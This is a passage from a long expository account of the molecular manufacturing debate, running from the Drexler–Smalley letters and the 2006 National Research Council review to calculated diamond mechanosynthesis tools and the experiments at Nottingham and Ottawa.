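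Smalley had also called both problems "fundamental", which is a claim about all possible machines, so one working machine is enough to refute it. The ribosome is a good counterexample because it positions amino acids one after another and neither problem stops it. But the ribosome makes the same kind of link repeatedly, and the soft chain it produces folds by itself, whereas building diamond would take several different reactions on a stiff, crowded surface. Freitas and Merkle ask why proteins should be the only precise structures that positioning can build. There is no obvious reason why they should be, but that doesn't establish whether diamond can be built this way.

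### Two open letters

On 16 April 2003 Drexler published an open letter accusing Smalley of misrepresenting him. He wrote that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never gripping individual atoms. He called the imaginary manipulators "Smalley fingers" because no actual proposal contained them. He ended by quoting Smalley's remark from 2000 that scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong". In the same remark, Smalley said that scientists who call something possible are "probably underestimating how long it will take", which is a fair caution about Drexler's side.

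Smalley promised to respond within weeks. After more than two months without a reply, Drexler (2003) tried to show in *Toward closure* that Smalley had contradicted himself. In 1999 Smalley told a US Senate committee that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time". In 2001 he ridiculed the idea of putting every atom in its place, and in March 2003 he again praised construction "one atom at a time". Drexler asked whether Smalley had changed his mind.

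The contradiction is weaker than it looks. As Drexler points out in the same letter, chemists control where each atom ends up whenever they make a pure compound, without gripping each atom. Smalley could therefore expect chemistry to reach atomic precision and still doubt that robot arms would.

### Enzymes, water and silicon

Smalley's reply appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, on 1 December 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters: Drexler's from April, Smalley's response, Drexler's counter and Smalley's conclusion.

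Smalley began by apologising for any offence. He welcomed Drexler's agreement that the fingers were impossible, but argued that larger building blocks would need even more fingers because they contain more atoms to control. This argument repeats the mistake about bonds. He then described two ways assemblers might work and saw a problem with each. If they work like enzymes, they can do precise chemistry, but only in water, so they can't build anything that is unstable in water. Smalley thought this ruled out silicon, steel, copper, aluminium and titanium, and therefore radios, lasers and computer memory. If assemblers work without water, they need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

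Drexler had written that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, do not need fingers. Smalley mistook this comparison for a proposal to use enzymes in the assemblers, and asked whether the robot had a living cell inside it to supply the enzymes.

He was also wrong that enzymes need water. In 1984 the chemists Zaks and Klibanov had reported in *Science* that many enzymes can work in organic solvents containing no water. The Foresight Institute pointed this out after the exchange, and added that a few enzymes act on vapours. Klibanov had found that leaving out water could help, because water often causes unwanted side reactions. However, none of this shows an enzyme making silicon or diamond, or supplies the chemistry Smalley had asked for.

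Even if enzymes did need water, that wouldn't rule out the materials on Smalley's list. Copper, for example, lasts for decades in water pipes. A better argument would have been that the atoms at the growing edge of a half-finished diamond or silicon crystal have unfilled bonds, and water would react with them before the next piece arrived. That is a good reason to build such materials in a vacuum, as Drexler had proposed.

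Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming robots. Most of his letter describes how the factory would be organised, including its computers, conveyors and spare machinery, and leaves the details to *Nanosystems*. Smalley had asked how the machine would detect and correct errors, but he mainly wanted to know which reactions it would use and in what medium. He complained, with some justice, that Drexler had "walked out of the room" where they were discussing chemistry.

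Drexler did give one good chemical answer, which was that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes, either in solution or by chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react on a surface and leave a solid. Diamond and silicon can form without water or enzymes, so Smalley's second alternative was less mysterious than he suggested. But vapour deposition exposes a whole surface to the gas, and Drexler still had to show that a machine could make the same sort of reaction happen only at one chosen site.

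By this time the two men were also arguing about different machines. Smalley was attacking the self-copying robots of *Engines of Creation*, which many readers had taken as the main idea, while Drexler was defending the desktop factory he had designed six years after the book.

### Whether position selects the reaction

In his final letter, Smalley drops the argument about fingers and makes his best one. He wrote that pushing two molecules together no more guarantees the right reaction than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. Something will react, he said, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want".

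Each atom can move in three directions, so describing the arrangement of ten atoms takes 30 numbers. A robot arm that carries a molecule can shift it in three directions and turn it about three axes, so the arm controls at most six numbers. Smalley thinks the uncontrolled motions will take the reaction off course unless a large group of surrounding atoms guides it, as in an enzyme.

Richard Jones, who doubts Drexler's programme for other reasons, rejects this argument in Soft Machines' *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*. Chemists control none of the 30 numbers in a flask, yet they get useful yields because some arrangements of the atoms have much less energy than others. Jones compares the possible arrangements to a landscape, with the starting materials in one valley, the product in another and a mountain pass between them. The atoms nearly always cross by the pass because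 every other route is a much harder climb. Fixing one reactant to a surface and holding the other in place leaves fewer ways for the reaction to go wrong. Jones concludes that Smalley's argument, if it worked, would also rule out ordinary chemistry.

Drexler's own answer was that controlling where molecules are does much to determine which reactions occur. Molecules that never meet can't react, so a machine that keeps the wrong ones apart avoids most side reactions. The tool can also surround the reaction site with chemical groups that imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. Because the machine holds the reactants in the best alignment, they can collide more than a trillion times a second. At a million operations a second, each operation could include up to a million collisions. If the energy barrier were 0.04 attojoules, about ten times the typical energy of thermal motion at room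 temperature, only about one collision in 16,000 would succeed, but the chance that all million would fail would be negligible.

Those million collisions also give the wrong reactions a million chances to occur. Keeping other molecules away prevents reactions with the wrong partners, but the two molecules that meet may be able to react in several ways. Drexler's advice in such cases was to choose different reactants, positions or neighbouring groups, or a different product. Chemists would do the same, but it works only if there are enough good choices.

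An experiment from 2000 partly supports both Drexler and Smalley. Hla and colleagues used an STM to make biphenyl, a molecule with two joined rings of carbon atoms, from two molecules of iodobenzene, each of which has one such ring. A machine could evidently carry out a chosen reaction between chosen molecules, and Jones thinks this is just the kind of reaction that Smalley's reasoning would forbid. But he also points out that it took place at 20 kelvin, or about −253 °C, and that bringing the pieces together wasn't enough. The researchers had to change the molecules' chemical state by passing electrons in and out through the STM's tip.

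The only part of Smalley's case that survives is his suspicion that the list of reliable reactions will be "very, very short". He doesn't prove it, and he overreaches when he treats Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agrees with him. Drexler doesn't prove the opposite either. Freitas and Merkle could point to calculated reactions using up to four tools at once and to a growing number of probe experiments, but nobody had built even a small piece of diamond this way. Experiments in Ottawa in 2025 and 2026 would provide evidence on this point.

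The list's contents may matter more than its length. The ribosome builds proteins from about twenty standard amino acids using a single type of link, and a short list would be enough for a nanofactory if it covered every part of the factory, including its tools.

### Speed and the first machine

In January 2004, the magazine published eight letters about the exchange. In Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, Merkle counted five in favour of molecular manufacturing, one against and two that seemed sceptical. He was not neutral, and eight published letters are weak evidence of what chemists in general thought.

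The exchange has a bigger limitation as a guide to how soon machines could turn matter into computers, because it was nearly all about whether single reactions work. Smalley's objections to those reactions, if correct, would have ruled out molecular manufacturing, but refuting them all would not have settled whether long sequences of reactions could be reliable, whether machinery could build itself, how it would be supplied with energy, or how long it would take to develop.

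Speed came up mainly in 2001. Smalley imagined an assembler placing up to a billion atoms a second. At that rate, one machine would need about 19 million years to place a mole of atoms (12 grams for carbon). He estimated that if the machines copied themselves, within a minute there would be enough of them to place a mole in under a millisecond. Starting from one machine, that would take about 60 doublings, or one per second.

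According to the rebuttal, *Nanosystems* assumes a million operations a second, a thousandth of Smalley's rate, and diamondoid machines working at his rate would overheat and decompose within milliseconds. At Drexler's doubling time of 10,000 seconds, 60 doublings would take about a week. That is still very fast, and the two men never discussed whether it was realistic. In December 2003 Drexler wrote that shrinking the moving parts a millionfold would make a factory a million times more productive for its weight. Smalley didn't respond to this, and the letters don't cover how to power or cool the machines.

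Bootstrapping got about as much attention. Drexler proposed starting with self-assembly, in which molecules join up in a liquid without anyone placing them (he still proposed this in 2015). He added that getting from there to a nanofactory would take a coordinated engineering effort, but he didn't estimate how long it would take. Smalley only scoffed at the assumption that "somehow we will work out a way" for an assembler to copy itself.

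In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle suggested that the first assembler or nanofactory could arrive between 2015 and 2019. They noted that 45 years passed between the first hand-operated mechanical replicator, in 1957, and the first fully automatic one, a LEGO robot, in 2002. They added the same 45 years to 1970 and 1974, when researchers assembled living amoebas by hand from the parts of other amoebas. The method was weak because it applied a time gap from plastic bricks to chemistry, and the forecast failed. They did qualify the prediction, writing that the schedule depended far more on money than on technical difficulty.

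### The dispute over funding

Drexler and his allies thought Smalley had cost them that money. In the magazine, Drexler blamed slow American progress on "the dangerous illusion that it is infeasible". The Foresight Institute complained that the National Nanotechnology Initiative had allocated none of its billions of dollars directly to molecular manufacturing, and that none of the two dozen or so presentations at the initiative's 2003 conference had covered the subject. The institute conceded that some of the research the initiative funded would eventually help.

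Smalley feared for the funding of the whole field. At the end of his last letter, he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He described a talk he had given to about 700 school students near Houston. Hundreds had written essays beforehand, and nearly half of the 30 best assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. Most of the 30 writers were deeply worried about them.

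In 2004 The New Atlantis, a journal that wanted Drexler's ideas to get a proper test, described a more specific quarrel over a bill to fund nanotechnology. An earlier version of the bill had ordered a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and research agenda if the study found it feasible. Late in the process, someone changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group. Its president, F. Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed their story of a "devious cabal", but another Alliance official had already admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study.

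That is good evidence that industry lobbying helped to kill the study. The exchange's own effect on funding is much less clear. The House of Representatives debated the bill on 20 November 2003, eleven days before the magazine published the letters, so the letters can hardly have changed its wording. Smalley's article and speeches may have changed it, because he was the initiative's most prominent scientific supporter. Nobody can know how much further the research would have got with government money.

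### The 2006 review

The study that Congress did order went to the National Research Council, which conducts studies for the US National Academies. Its committee held a workshop in February 2005 and chose to look beyond self-assembly to systems that build complex products with molecular precision. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), concluded that self-assembly can make simple materials and devices but is unlikely to produce complicated ones in quantity because it has no way to correct errors.

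The committee sided with neither Smalley's "never" nor Drexler's statement that his proposal "rests on well-established physical principles". Its chapter on machines of Drexler's kind, in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), treats their error rates, speed, energy efficiency and the range of reactions they could perform as unpredictable. The range of reactions is the issue behind Smalley's short list. The committee also reported that most scientists and engineers in the field thought it too early to predict what such systems could ultimately do.

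The committee also considered how to make the tools that molecular manufacturing would need, a problem the letters had barely addressed. It thought that building large three-dimensional structures with covalent bonds might be easy, but only with tools that didn't exist yet. A calculation can show that such a tool would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee therefore judged that Drexler's arguments did not yet amount to a research plan.

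The committee did find experiments that went beyond moving loosely attached atoms. Besides the biphenyl reaction, it cited work from the 1990s by Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois, which covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and removed chosen hydrogen atoms with an STM. The patterns lasted at room temperature. Australian researchers had since used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal. The committee called these experiments slow and very difficult, and saw a "vast gulf" between them and factory production. It calculated that if chipmakers went on halving the size of their smallest features every five years or so, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, though it warned that the actual course would depend on unpredictable factors.

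Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented the review as encouraging, and in one respect it was. The committee recommended funding experiments. It also suggested that researchers identify a few basic steps critical to the long-term goal and attempt demonstrations that would be valuable even if a nanofactory was never built.

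## Calculated tools for building diamond and the first attempt to test them

In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues at Osaka University removed single silicon atoms from a crystal surface and put other atoms in their place, using only mechanical force. They used an atomic force microscope (AFM), a relative of the STM, which has a sharp tip at the end of a tiny springy beam. The beam vibrates at its natural frequency, and any force between the tip and the surface shifts that frequency slightly.

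The team worked in a vacuum at 78 kelvin, about −195 °C. They pressed the tip gently onto one silicon atom until the atom came loose, leaving a hole without disturbing the atoms around it. Then they pressed the tip over the hole, and an atom from the tip filled it. *Mechanical Atom Manipulation and Artificial Nanostructuring at Low Temperature* (Oyabu, Custance and colleagues, 2006) calls the process purely mechanical because the team applied no voltage between the tip and the surface. The biphenyl experiment of 2000 had needed an electric current to break and form bonds.

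The team couldn't measure the force in 2003 because the size of the beam's vibration varied. Oyabu, Custance and colleagues repeated the experiment on germanium with a steady vibration in *Measuring the forces during the mechanical vertical manipulation of single atoms* (2005). Some tips pulled the atom out and others pushed it out, apparently because the last few atoms of each tip were arranged differently. By 2008, researchers could swap atoms between the tip and the surface, according to Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS, 2008). They replaced tin atoms with silicon atoms one at a time, at room temperature, to draw the letters "Si".

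These experiments show that force alone can break and form covalent bonds at a chosen place. But they built nothing above the original surface, since each new atom filled a hole or replaced another atom, and they involved no carbon. No one designed the end of the tip, either. Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist, argues in a comment on Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible? The debate continues* that using a plain tip isn't mechanosynthesis, because Drexler meant the term for reactive molecules chosen in advance. The Osaka work counts under a looser definition, but a factory could hardly rely on a tool whose end differs from one tip to the next.

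### Placing carbon two atoms at a time

The most thoroughly calculated tool for building diamond is a small cage of diamond-like carbon that includes two germanium atoms. These hold a pair of carbon atoms, called a dimer. Merkle and Freitas published the design in 2003. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Annotated Bibliography on Diamond Mechanosynthesis* describes it as the first complete tool proposed for placing carbon on diamond.

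The tool presses the dimer onto bare diamond, and the dimer bonds to the surface while still attached to the germanium. When the tool pulls away, the germanium bonds should break first, because carbon bonds more strongly to carbon than to germanium. Duwez and colleagues demonstrated the same principle at room temperature in 2006, using an AFM tip with a long polymer molecule attached. The polymer bonded to a silicon surface, and when the tip pulled back, the weakest bond, between the polymer and the tip, broke.

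Nobody had a dimer tool to test, so Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators calculated what it would do. They used density functional theory, a method that estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms from how its electrons are spread out. A full calculation has five parts:

1. Find the energy of the loaded tool and the surface when they are far apart.
2. Bring the tool closer in small steps and let the nearby atoms settle. The highest energy along the way gives the barrier.
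3. Pull the tool back and see which bonds break.
4. Search for other arrangements that the atoms could settle into, and find the barriers around each.
5. Work out how to reload the empty tool, for instance from acetylene, a gas whose molecules already contain two carbon atoms.

The energies favour the reaction. *Growth of (110) diamond using pure dicarbon* calculated that a free dimer landing on bare diamond releases 1.3 to 1.6 attojoules, about three times the energy needed to break a bond between two carbon atoms, and that the barrier is at most 0.1 attojoules. Less energy is released when a tool delivers the dimer, because the tool has to hold it firmly enough to carry it. In 2005 Allis and Drexler designed a different tool, with which each transfer would still release more than 0.26 attojoules on average. They estimated that about one transfer in 10²⁴ would fail at room temperature.

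That figure covers only dimers that stay on the tool, but a dimer can also leave the tool and bond in the wrong way. In 2004 Peng, Freitas and Merkle calculated what could happen when a second dimer lands close to the first on bare diamond. They found 19 arrangements in which the atoms could settle. In five of them, the atoms would have to cross a barrier of more than 0.08 attojoules to reach the best arrangement, so Peng and colleagues classed these as stable defects. With three dimers there were 35 arrangements, including ten stable defects.

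Such a defect lasts much longer if the energy barrier is higher. If the atoms have ten trillion chances a second to cross it, a barrier of 0.08 attojoules holds them for about 25 microseconds at room temperature. A machine working at Drexler's speed would have done 25 more operations by then, possibly on top of the defect. With a barrier twice as high, the defect would last nearly two hours.

### The 2006 simulations

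In *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, Peng, Freitas and colleagues (2006) went further by simulating the atoms' motion. They used a 200-atom diamond surface and compared tools containing silicon, germanium and tin. The Nanofactory Collaboration puts the computing time at over 100,000 processor hours, or more than 11 years on a single processor.

The silicon tool worked at 80 kelvin but became uncontrollable at 300 kelvin. The germanium tool worked at both temperatures. The tin tool deposited its dimer reliably but was left distorted once empty. In the simulations at 300 kelvin, the germanium tool also placed a second dimer one space away from the first and then a third in the gap between them.

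Peng and colleagues then moved the tool off target to see how much error the reaction would tolerate. An isolated dimer could be 0.05 nanometres off across the parallel troughs of the bare surface and 0.1 nanometres off along them. A dimer going into the gap could be 0.1 nanometres off across the troughs but only 0.03 nanometres off along them. The tool could also be twisted by up to 30 degrees for the isolated dimer, but by only 10 degrees in one direction for the dimer in the gap.

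By the spring formula from Drexler's design, an arm with a stiffness of 10 N/m has a typical error of 0.02 nanometres at room temperature, so its tip would be outside the 0.03-nanometre limit about one-seventh of the time. Cooling it to 80 kelvin would reduce that to less than once in 200 tries. To reach Drexler's target of one error in 10¹⁵ through stiffness alone, the arm and tool together would need about 300 N/m at room temperature, or 80 N/m at 80 kelvin. A single bond between two carbon atoms has a stiffness of roughly 450 N/m when stretched and is far softer when bent, so a sideways stiffness of 300 N/m looks unrealistic. This estimate treats the limit as a sharp cutoff, which it surely isn't, but it suggests that designers would need colder machinery or a reaction that tolerates larger errors.

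Better handles would help too. Peng and colleagues found that adding a crossbar in the handle's floppiest direction halved the uncertainty in the dimer's position, which is equivalent to making the handle four times as stiff.

### A set of tools that can make itself

A dimer tool alone can't build diamond. Bare diamond is highly reactive, so a growing part needs a covering of hydrogen, and the machine must remove hydrogen wherever it adds carbon. The proposed tool for removing it ends in two carbon atoms joined by a triple bond, with one unpaired electron at the tip. Calculations from 1991 and 2006 found that this group attracts hydrogen so strongly that it would pull an atom off diamond with no energy barrier. Those calculations used isobutane, a small molecule of carbon and hydrogen, to represent the diamond surface.

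Freitas and Merkle brought these reactions together in *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008), the result of three years' work. They describe nine tools. The three main ones remove hydrogen, add hydrogen and place dimers, and the other six mostly help to build and recharge them. The feedstock is four simple substances: methane, acetylene, hydrogen and a gas containing germanium. Freitas and Merkle used density functional theory to work out 65 reaction sequences with 328 steps and to examine 354 unwanted side reactions.

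According to calculations, the nine tools can make diamond, graphene (a single sheet of carbon atoms), carbon nanotubes and more of themselves. This fills much of the gap in *Nanosystems*, which had no complete sequence for making a working part. It also gives the tools full closure, but that closure doesn't cover the arms, motors, sensors and vacuum walls of a nanofactory. Someone would also still have to make the first tools by another method.

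Freitas and Merkle expect high reliability at 80 kelvin but only moderate reliability at 300. Because error rates depend exponentially on temperature, a reaction that goes wrong once in ten million times at 300 kelvin would go wrong about once in 10²⁶ times at 80 kelvin. But even a perfect refrigerator would need three kilowatts to keep Drexler's one-kilogram factory at 80 kelvin, on top of the 1.1 kilowatts the factory uses.

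The calculations also represent the tools and the surface as small clusters of atoms, and they assume that the tool arrives in the right place at the right angle and that no stray molecule gets there first. Most of the results are energies of stationary arrangements of atoms, so they show which reactions should be easy but not how often a moving tool would succeed.

### Steps that nobody knew how to take

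Moriarty had begun making these points in late 2004, in an eight-page letter to Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the consequences of molecular manufacturing. Their correspondence, which grew to 56 pages, is more useful than the Drexler–Smalley letters because Moriarty built things with probe microscopes for a living and asked how he would do the experiment.

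Moriarty began with how the first tool would be made. *How To Make a Nanodiamond* (Freitas, 2004) proposed making the tool molecules in bulk by ordinary chemistry, attaching one upside down to a surface, and growing a diamond crystal around its exposed end by vapour deposition. The experimenter would then break off the crystal and use it as a handle. Moriarty objected that the handle had to grow as an inverted pyramid. Other researchers had grown diamond from seed molecules, but never in that shape. Richard Jones, who published the exchange, thought the pyramid probably wouldn't form.

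Phoenix replied in Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible? The debate moves up a gear* that Freitas had a second method, which was to lower a broken AFM tip onto the molecule and let the two bond. Moriarty quoted Freitas's own verdict that this would make "an inferior tool", because nobody could properly control the molecule's position, angle or stiffness. Phoenix was right that the proposal didn't depend on pyramids, but neither method would make a good enough tool for the reactions that Freitas and Merkle had calculated.

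Changing tools is another difficulty. Moriarty sketched a seven-step sequence in which the microscope has to put down one tool, pick up another and return to the same atom. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge the problem in *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*. They most urgently request a microscope that can travel a micrometre and come back to within 0.02 to 0.05 nanometres of its starting point. A microscope with two tips would avoid some of the travel, but Moriarty thought it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect even a basic demonstration within five years.

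Contamination looks easier to deal with. In a good laboratory vacuum, a stray molecule would ruin an exposed reactive site after about 1,000 seconds. Freitas and Merkle point out in their list that a sealed box of 10,000 cubic micrometres at the same pressure would contain, on average, less than one stray molecule. That would suit a nanofactory, but it doesn't help the first experimenter, who has to work in a vacuum chamber large enough for a microscope.

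Moriarty also revived a version of Smalley's "fat fingers" objection. One reaction in *Nanosystems* brings two tools to the same spot at right angles, and he thought even a tip with a one-nanometre radius would be too blunt. Hal Finney, who had followed the Smalley dispute closely, replied that Drexler was describing a mature technology, not tips that anyone could make in 2005. Moriarty answered that surface physics would limit the shape of any tip, however advanced the technology. He may be right about that reaction, but the calculated hydrogen tool needs only one tip to take hydrogen from diamond, so his objection would not rule out the whole approach.

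These objections are all about work that developers would have to do. They matter mainly for how long development would take, and they are good reason to doubt a short schedule that depends on existing microscopes.

### Objections that could rule it out

Atoms at the surface of a crystal have unfilled bonds, and they often move to new positions where they can bond to one another. If half-built diamond parts did this unpredictably, no sequence of placements would work, because the next site wouldn't be at its planned position. Phoenix's answer was to "just choose a different surface". Moriarty replied that very few bare surfaces keep their atoms in place. Jones explains in Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week* that this limits the choice of materials, and that diamond covered with hydrogen is the best candidate.

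Freitas and Merkle concede in their list that only "a very small subset" of bare surfaces keep their atomic arrangement, the best-known being the diamond surface used in the 2006 simulations. They also suggest that some rearrangements might be harmless or reversible, since putting hydrogen back on another diamond surface restores its original structure. But they list as an open question whether small gears and bearings would be stable, along with the half-finished shapes each part would pass through during construction. This possible instability is the most serious of the objections. Calculations could settle it part by part, and a few unstable parts would matter much less than a general tendency for small pieces of diamond to rearrange.

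Unreliable reactions would be just as fatal. Moriarty pointed out that an early simulation of the dimer tool had succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, and said this "does not bode well for an experiment". At that rate, the tool would place ten dimers in a row correctly about once in ten million attempts. Phoenix had suggested that a factory might not need spare machinery at the smallest scale, only for units between 100 nanometres and a micrometre across, and Moriarty asked whether Phoenix was assuming that individual reactions never fail. The 2006 simulations were a better answer because they found conditions in which the germanium tool worked. But a few successful placements can't show whether a reaction fails once in a hundred times or once in a billion, and accurate simulations took far too much computing to run millions of them.

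Jones had broader doubts about the machines that the reactions would make. He argued that heat makes small parts flex and shake, so they can't fit together as closely as parts in an ordinary machine. Freitas and Merkle rely on stiff structures and, for the early experiments, low temperatures. This is sensible for a short tool on a solid handle, but a factory would also have long belts and many joints, each of which adds some movement.

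Jones also expected high friction, because a nanofactory would have an enormous area of surfaces sliding past each other at high speed. Supporters have tested their reply about mismatched surfaces mostly by calculation. Friction would more likely slow a factory than stop it. Where drag increases with speed, a slower machine loses less energy per operation, so a designer could accept a longer doubling time to reduce heat.

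Sticking could stop a machine. Jones thought it wiser to exploit the weak attraction between small parts, as living cells do, than to fight it. Freitas and Merkle plan to use some of this attraction in grippers that hold finished parts. A covering of hydrogen would keep the parts from bonding permanently. The gripper would still have to release them, and *Remaining Technical Challenges* leaves its design for future work.

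Moriarty's most general complaint was that supporters respond to every failed reaction with another suggestion. Jones added that each material they abandon takes them further from a machine that can build almost anything. This is a strong objection to the promises in *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler wrote of assemblers using almost any reactive molecule known to chemists. It matters less for turning matter into computers. A factory that could make only diamond and a few related materials would be enough if its own parts and a decent processor could be made from them.

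### The Nottingham project

Moriarty and Freitas kept talking privately after January 2005. At a public debate in Nottingham that August, Moriarty complained that nobody had done even the most basic experiment, removing a hydrogen atom from diamond mechanically. Researchers had removed hydrogen from diamond with an STM in 2003, but they used an electric current. Moriarty decided to try the mechanical experiment himself.

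Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that a British research council had awarded Moriarty £1.53 million over five years, starting that October, to test predictions from the Minimal Toolset. The money would pay for a postdoctoral researcher, four doctoral students and a new low-temperature microscope. Freitas and Merkle joined as partners. Moriarty stressed that he still opposed Drexler's wider programme, and that the correspondence with Phoenix had "firmed up" his opposition.

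In 2011, Moriarty said that the work on diamond wasn't going well and that silicon looked more hopeful, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*. The reason was partly practical. GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014) records that it is easier to prepare large, flat areas of silicon with few defects. Pure diamond also conducts electricity very poorly, which makes it awkward to examine with an STM.

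Suitable tips were also hard to make. During the correspondence, Moriarty described diamond tips that other researchers had shaped with an ion beam. With a radius of about 30 nanometres, they were far too blunt, and the beam left them coated in disordered carbon 10 to 20 nanometres thick. Metal tips could end in a single atom, but metal was poorly suited to the planned reactions. In 2014, Moriarty still listed the state of the tip's end among the main obstacles, because researchers needed to know which atoms were there and to restore them after each change.

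The project's clearest result was on silicon. The atoms on one silicon surface form tilted pairs, with one atom higher than the other. Sweetman, Moriarty and colleagues (2011), in *Toggling Bistable Atoms via Mechanical Switching of Bond Angle*, reversed the tilt of chosen pairs by briefly forming a single covalent bond between an AFM tip and an atom. They controlled the motion by force alone, but added no atoms. They also found that a pair's response depended on its surroundings, including atoms some distance away, so a reaction calculated for one site may not work the same way across a whole surface.

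By 2014 Moriarty considered atomically precise manufacturing "probably feasible" in principle for a fairly narrow range of materials, with silicon more promising than diamond. He told GiveWell that, on an optimistic view, microscopes might be building small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, and that advanced manufacturing was extremely unlikely before then. Those forecasts were for human researchers working at their usual pace.

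Progress on single steps continued elsewhere. In 2017 Huff and colleagues, working with the Canadian physicist Robert Wolkow, used a voltage to load a hydrogen atom onto an AFM tip. They then turned the voltage off and lowered the tip to a silicon atom with an unfilled bond, and the hydrogen bonded to the silicon. The Nanofactory Collaboration counts this as the first purely mechanical donation of hydrogen, though picking the atom up still took electricity. The tool was a microscope tip rather than a designed molecule like those researchers in Ottawa have tested since 2025.

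## The Ottawa mechanosynthesis experiments of 2025 and 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has designed molecules and microscopes for mechanosynthesis. It is a subsidiary of the Canadian Bank Note Company, a security printer, and the Canadian government pays part of its costs. Freitas, Merkle, Allis and Taleana Huff, who led the 2017 hydrogen experiment, co-authored its main papers.

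The company first published experiments in August 2025. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (Huff, Blue et al., 2025) described a molecule that could serve as a tool. It has a germanium atom with four arms. Three arms bond to a silicon surface, and the fourth points away from it and becomes reactive once it loses an iodine atom. In his announcement of the paper, Allis said that the last of the earlier theoretical papers had come out in 2011, after which the group filed patents instead. Three more papers, published between December 2025 and mid-2026, report using larger molecules to break and form chosen bonds.

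### An upside-down microscope

In an ordinary STM, the tool is a sharp tip, and researchers seldom know exactly which atoms are at its end. This makes it hard to move atoms between tip and surface, as Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, a review of two decades of probe microscopy by Moriarty's group at Nottingham. Microscopists routinely reshape a tip by pushing it into the surface until it gives good images, so any contact that deposits or removes an atom may also change the tip. The group had tried to transfer hydrogen from a tip to silicon, without success.

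Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, get around this by swapping the roles of tip and surface. The moving probe is blunt and carries the workpiece, while the tools stand on the surface below it. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Etch a silicon chip to leave a pyramid about 200 micrometres tall, and heat it to 1,200 °C for five minutes. This leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across at the top, which is the building site. In most of the experiments, a layer of hydrogen covers it.
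2. Scatter tool molecules thinly over a flat piece of silicon.
3. Scan the probe over the molecules. An upright molecule is much sharper than the probe, so the current through it produces an image of the terrace.
4. Choose a molecule and raise the voltage to about 4 volts, until its iodine cap comes off.
5. Line up the molecule with the target and set the voltage to zero.
6. Move the probe towards the molecule by a set distance, draw it back and take another image. If nothing has changed, go 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) deeper and try again.
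7. Move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

The tool used in most of the experiments is a small cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it. Three flexible legs anchor the cage to the silicon. The germanium atom, at the top, holds a pair of carbon atoms with the iodine cap at the end. Without the cap, the molecule ends in the same reactive group that theorists had proposed since 1991 for removing hydrogen from diamond. The tool can also transfer its carbon pair, because the pair's bond to germanium is fairly weak.

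The arrangement solves much of the tool-changing problem that Moriarty had raised with Phoenix. To change tools, the researchers move to another molecule. The new molecule produces its own image of the building site, so they don't have to return the microscope there blindly to within a fraction of an atom's width.

It also gives the team a known surface to build on. They had first tried to make flat silicon probes inside the microscope, which took from a few hours to a month and often failed. Heating a chip takes minutes, and they can heat the same chip at least a dozen times.

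### Removing hydrogen

Barrera and colleagues began by pulling single hydrogen atoms off the probe. They calculate that when the tool is slightly too far away, a hydrogen atom must cross an energy barrier of about 0.19 attojoules to reach it. The experiment ran at 4.4 kelvin, where the typical thermal energy is only 0.00006 attojoules, so heat would essentially never carry the atom across. Moving the surfaces about 0.1 nanometres closer removes the barrier, so the atom can transfer without the heat that reactions in a flask rely on.

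In these early tests, the tool removed hydrogen atoms very reliably but sometimes removed the wrong one. It removed a single atom in 27 of 28 trials, but the paper's supplement shows that only 20 of those atoms were the intended ones. The team then tried to remove a second atom next to the first, to make a pair of reactive sites. The tool removed one atom in all 24 trials, and the right one in 21. If the two steps are independent, the chance of getting both atoms right is 20/28 × 21/24, or about 62 per cent.

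In the one outright failure, the tool apparently broke between two approaches, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area of the probe. A builder would lose the whole workpiece to such a failure, not just one atom.

### Placing carbon

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same tool to add atoms. They removed two hydrogen atoms from facing sites on neighbouring rows of silicon, this time with voltage pulses. Then they removed a tool's iodine cap, set the voltage to zero and pressed the tool against the prepared site at 4 kelvin.

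According to their simulations, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the exposed silicon atoms. As the probe draws back, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The carbon pair then leans across the gap between the rows and bonds to the silicon on the other side.

Cowie and colleagues repeated this with new tools to make an X from nine carbon pairs. The pairs bond to the silicon but not to one another, so the X is a pattern on the surface, not a single piece of carbon.

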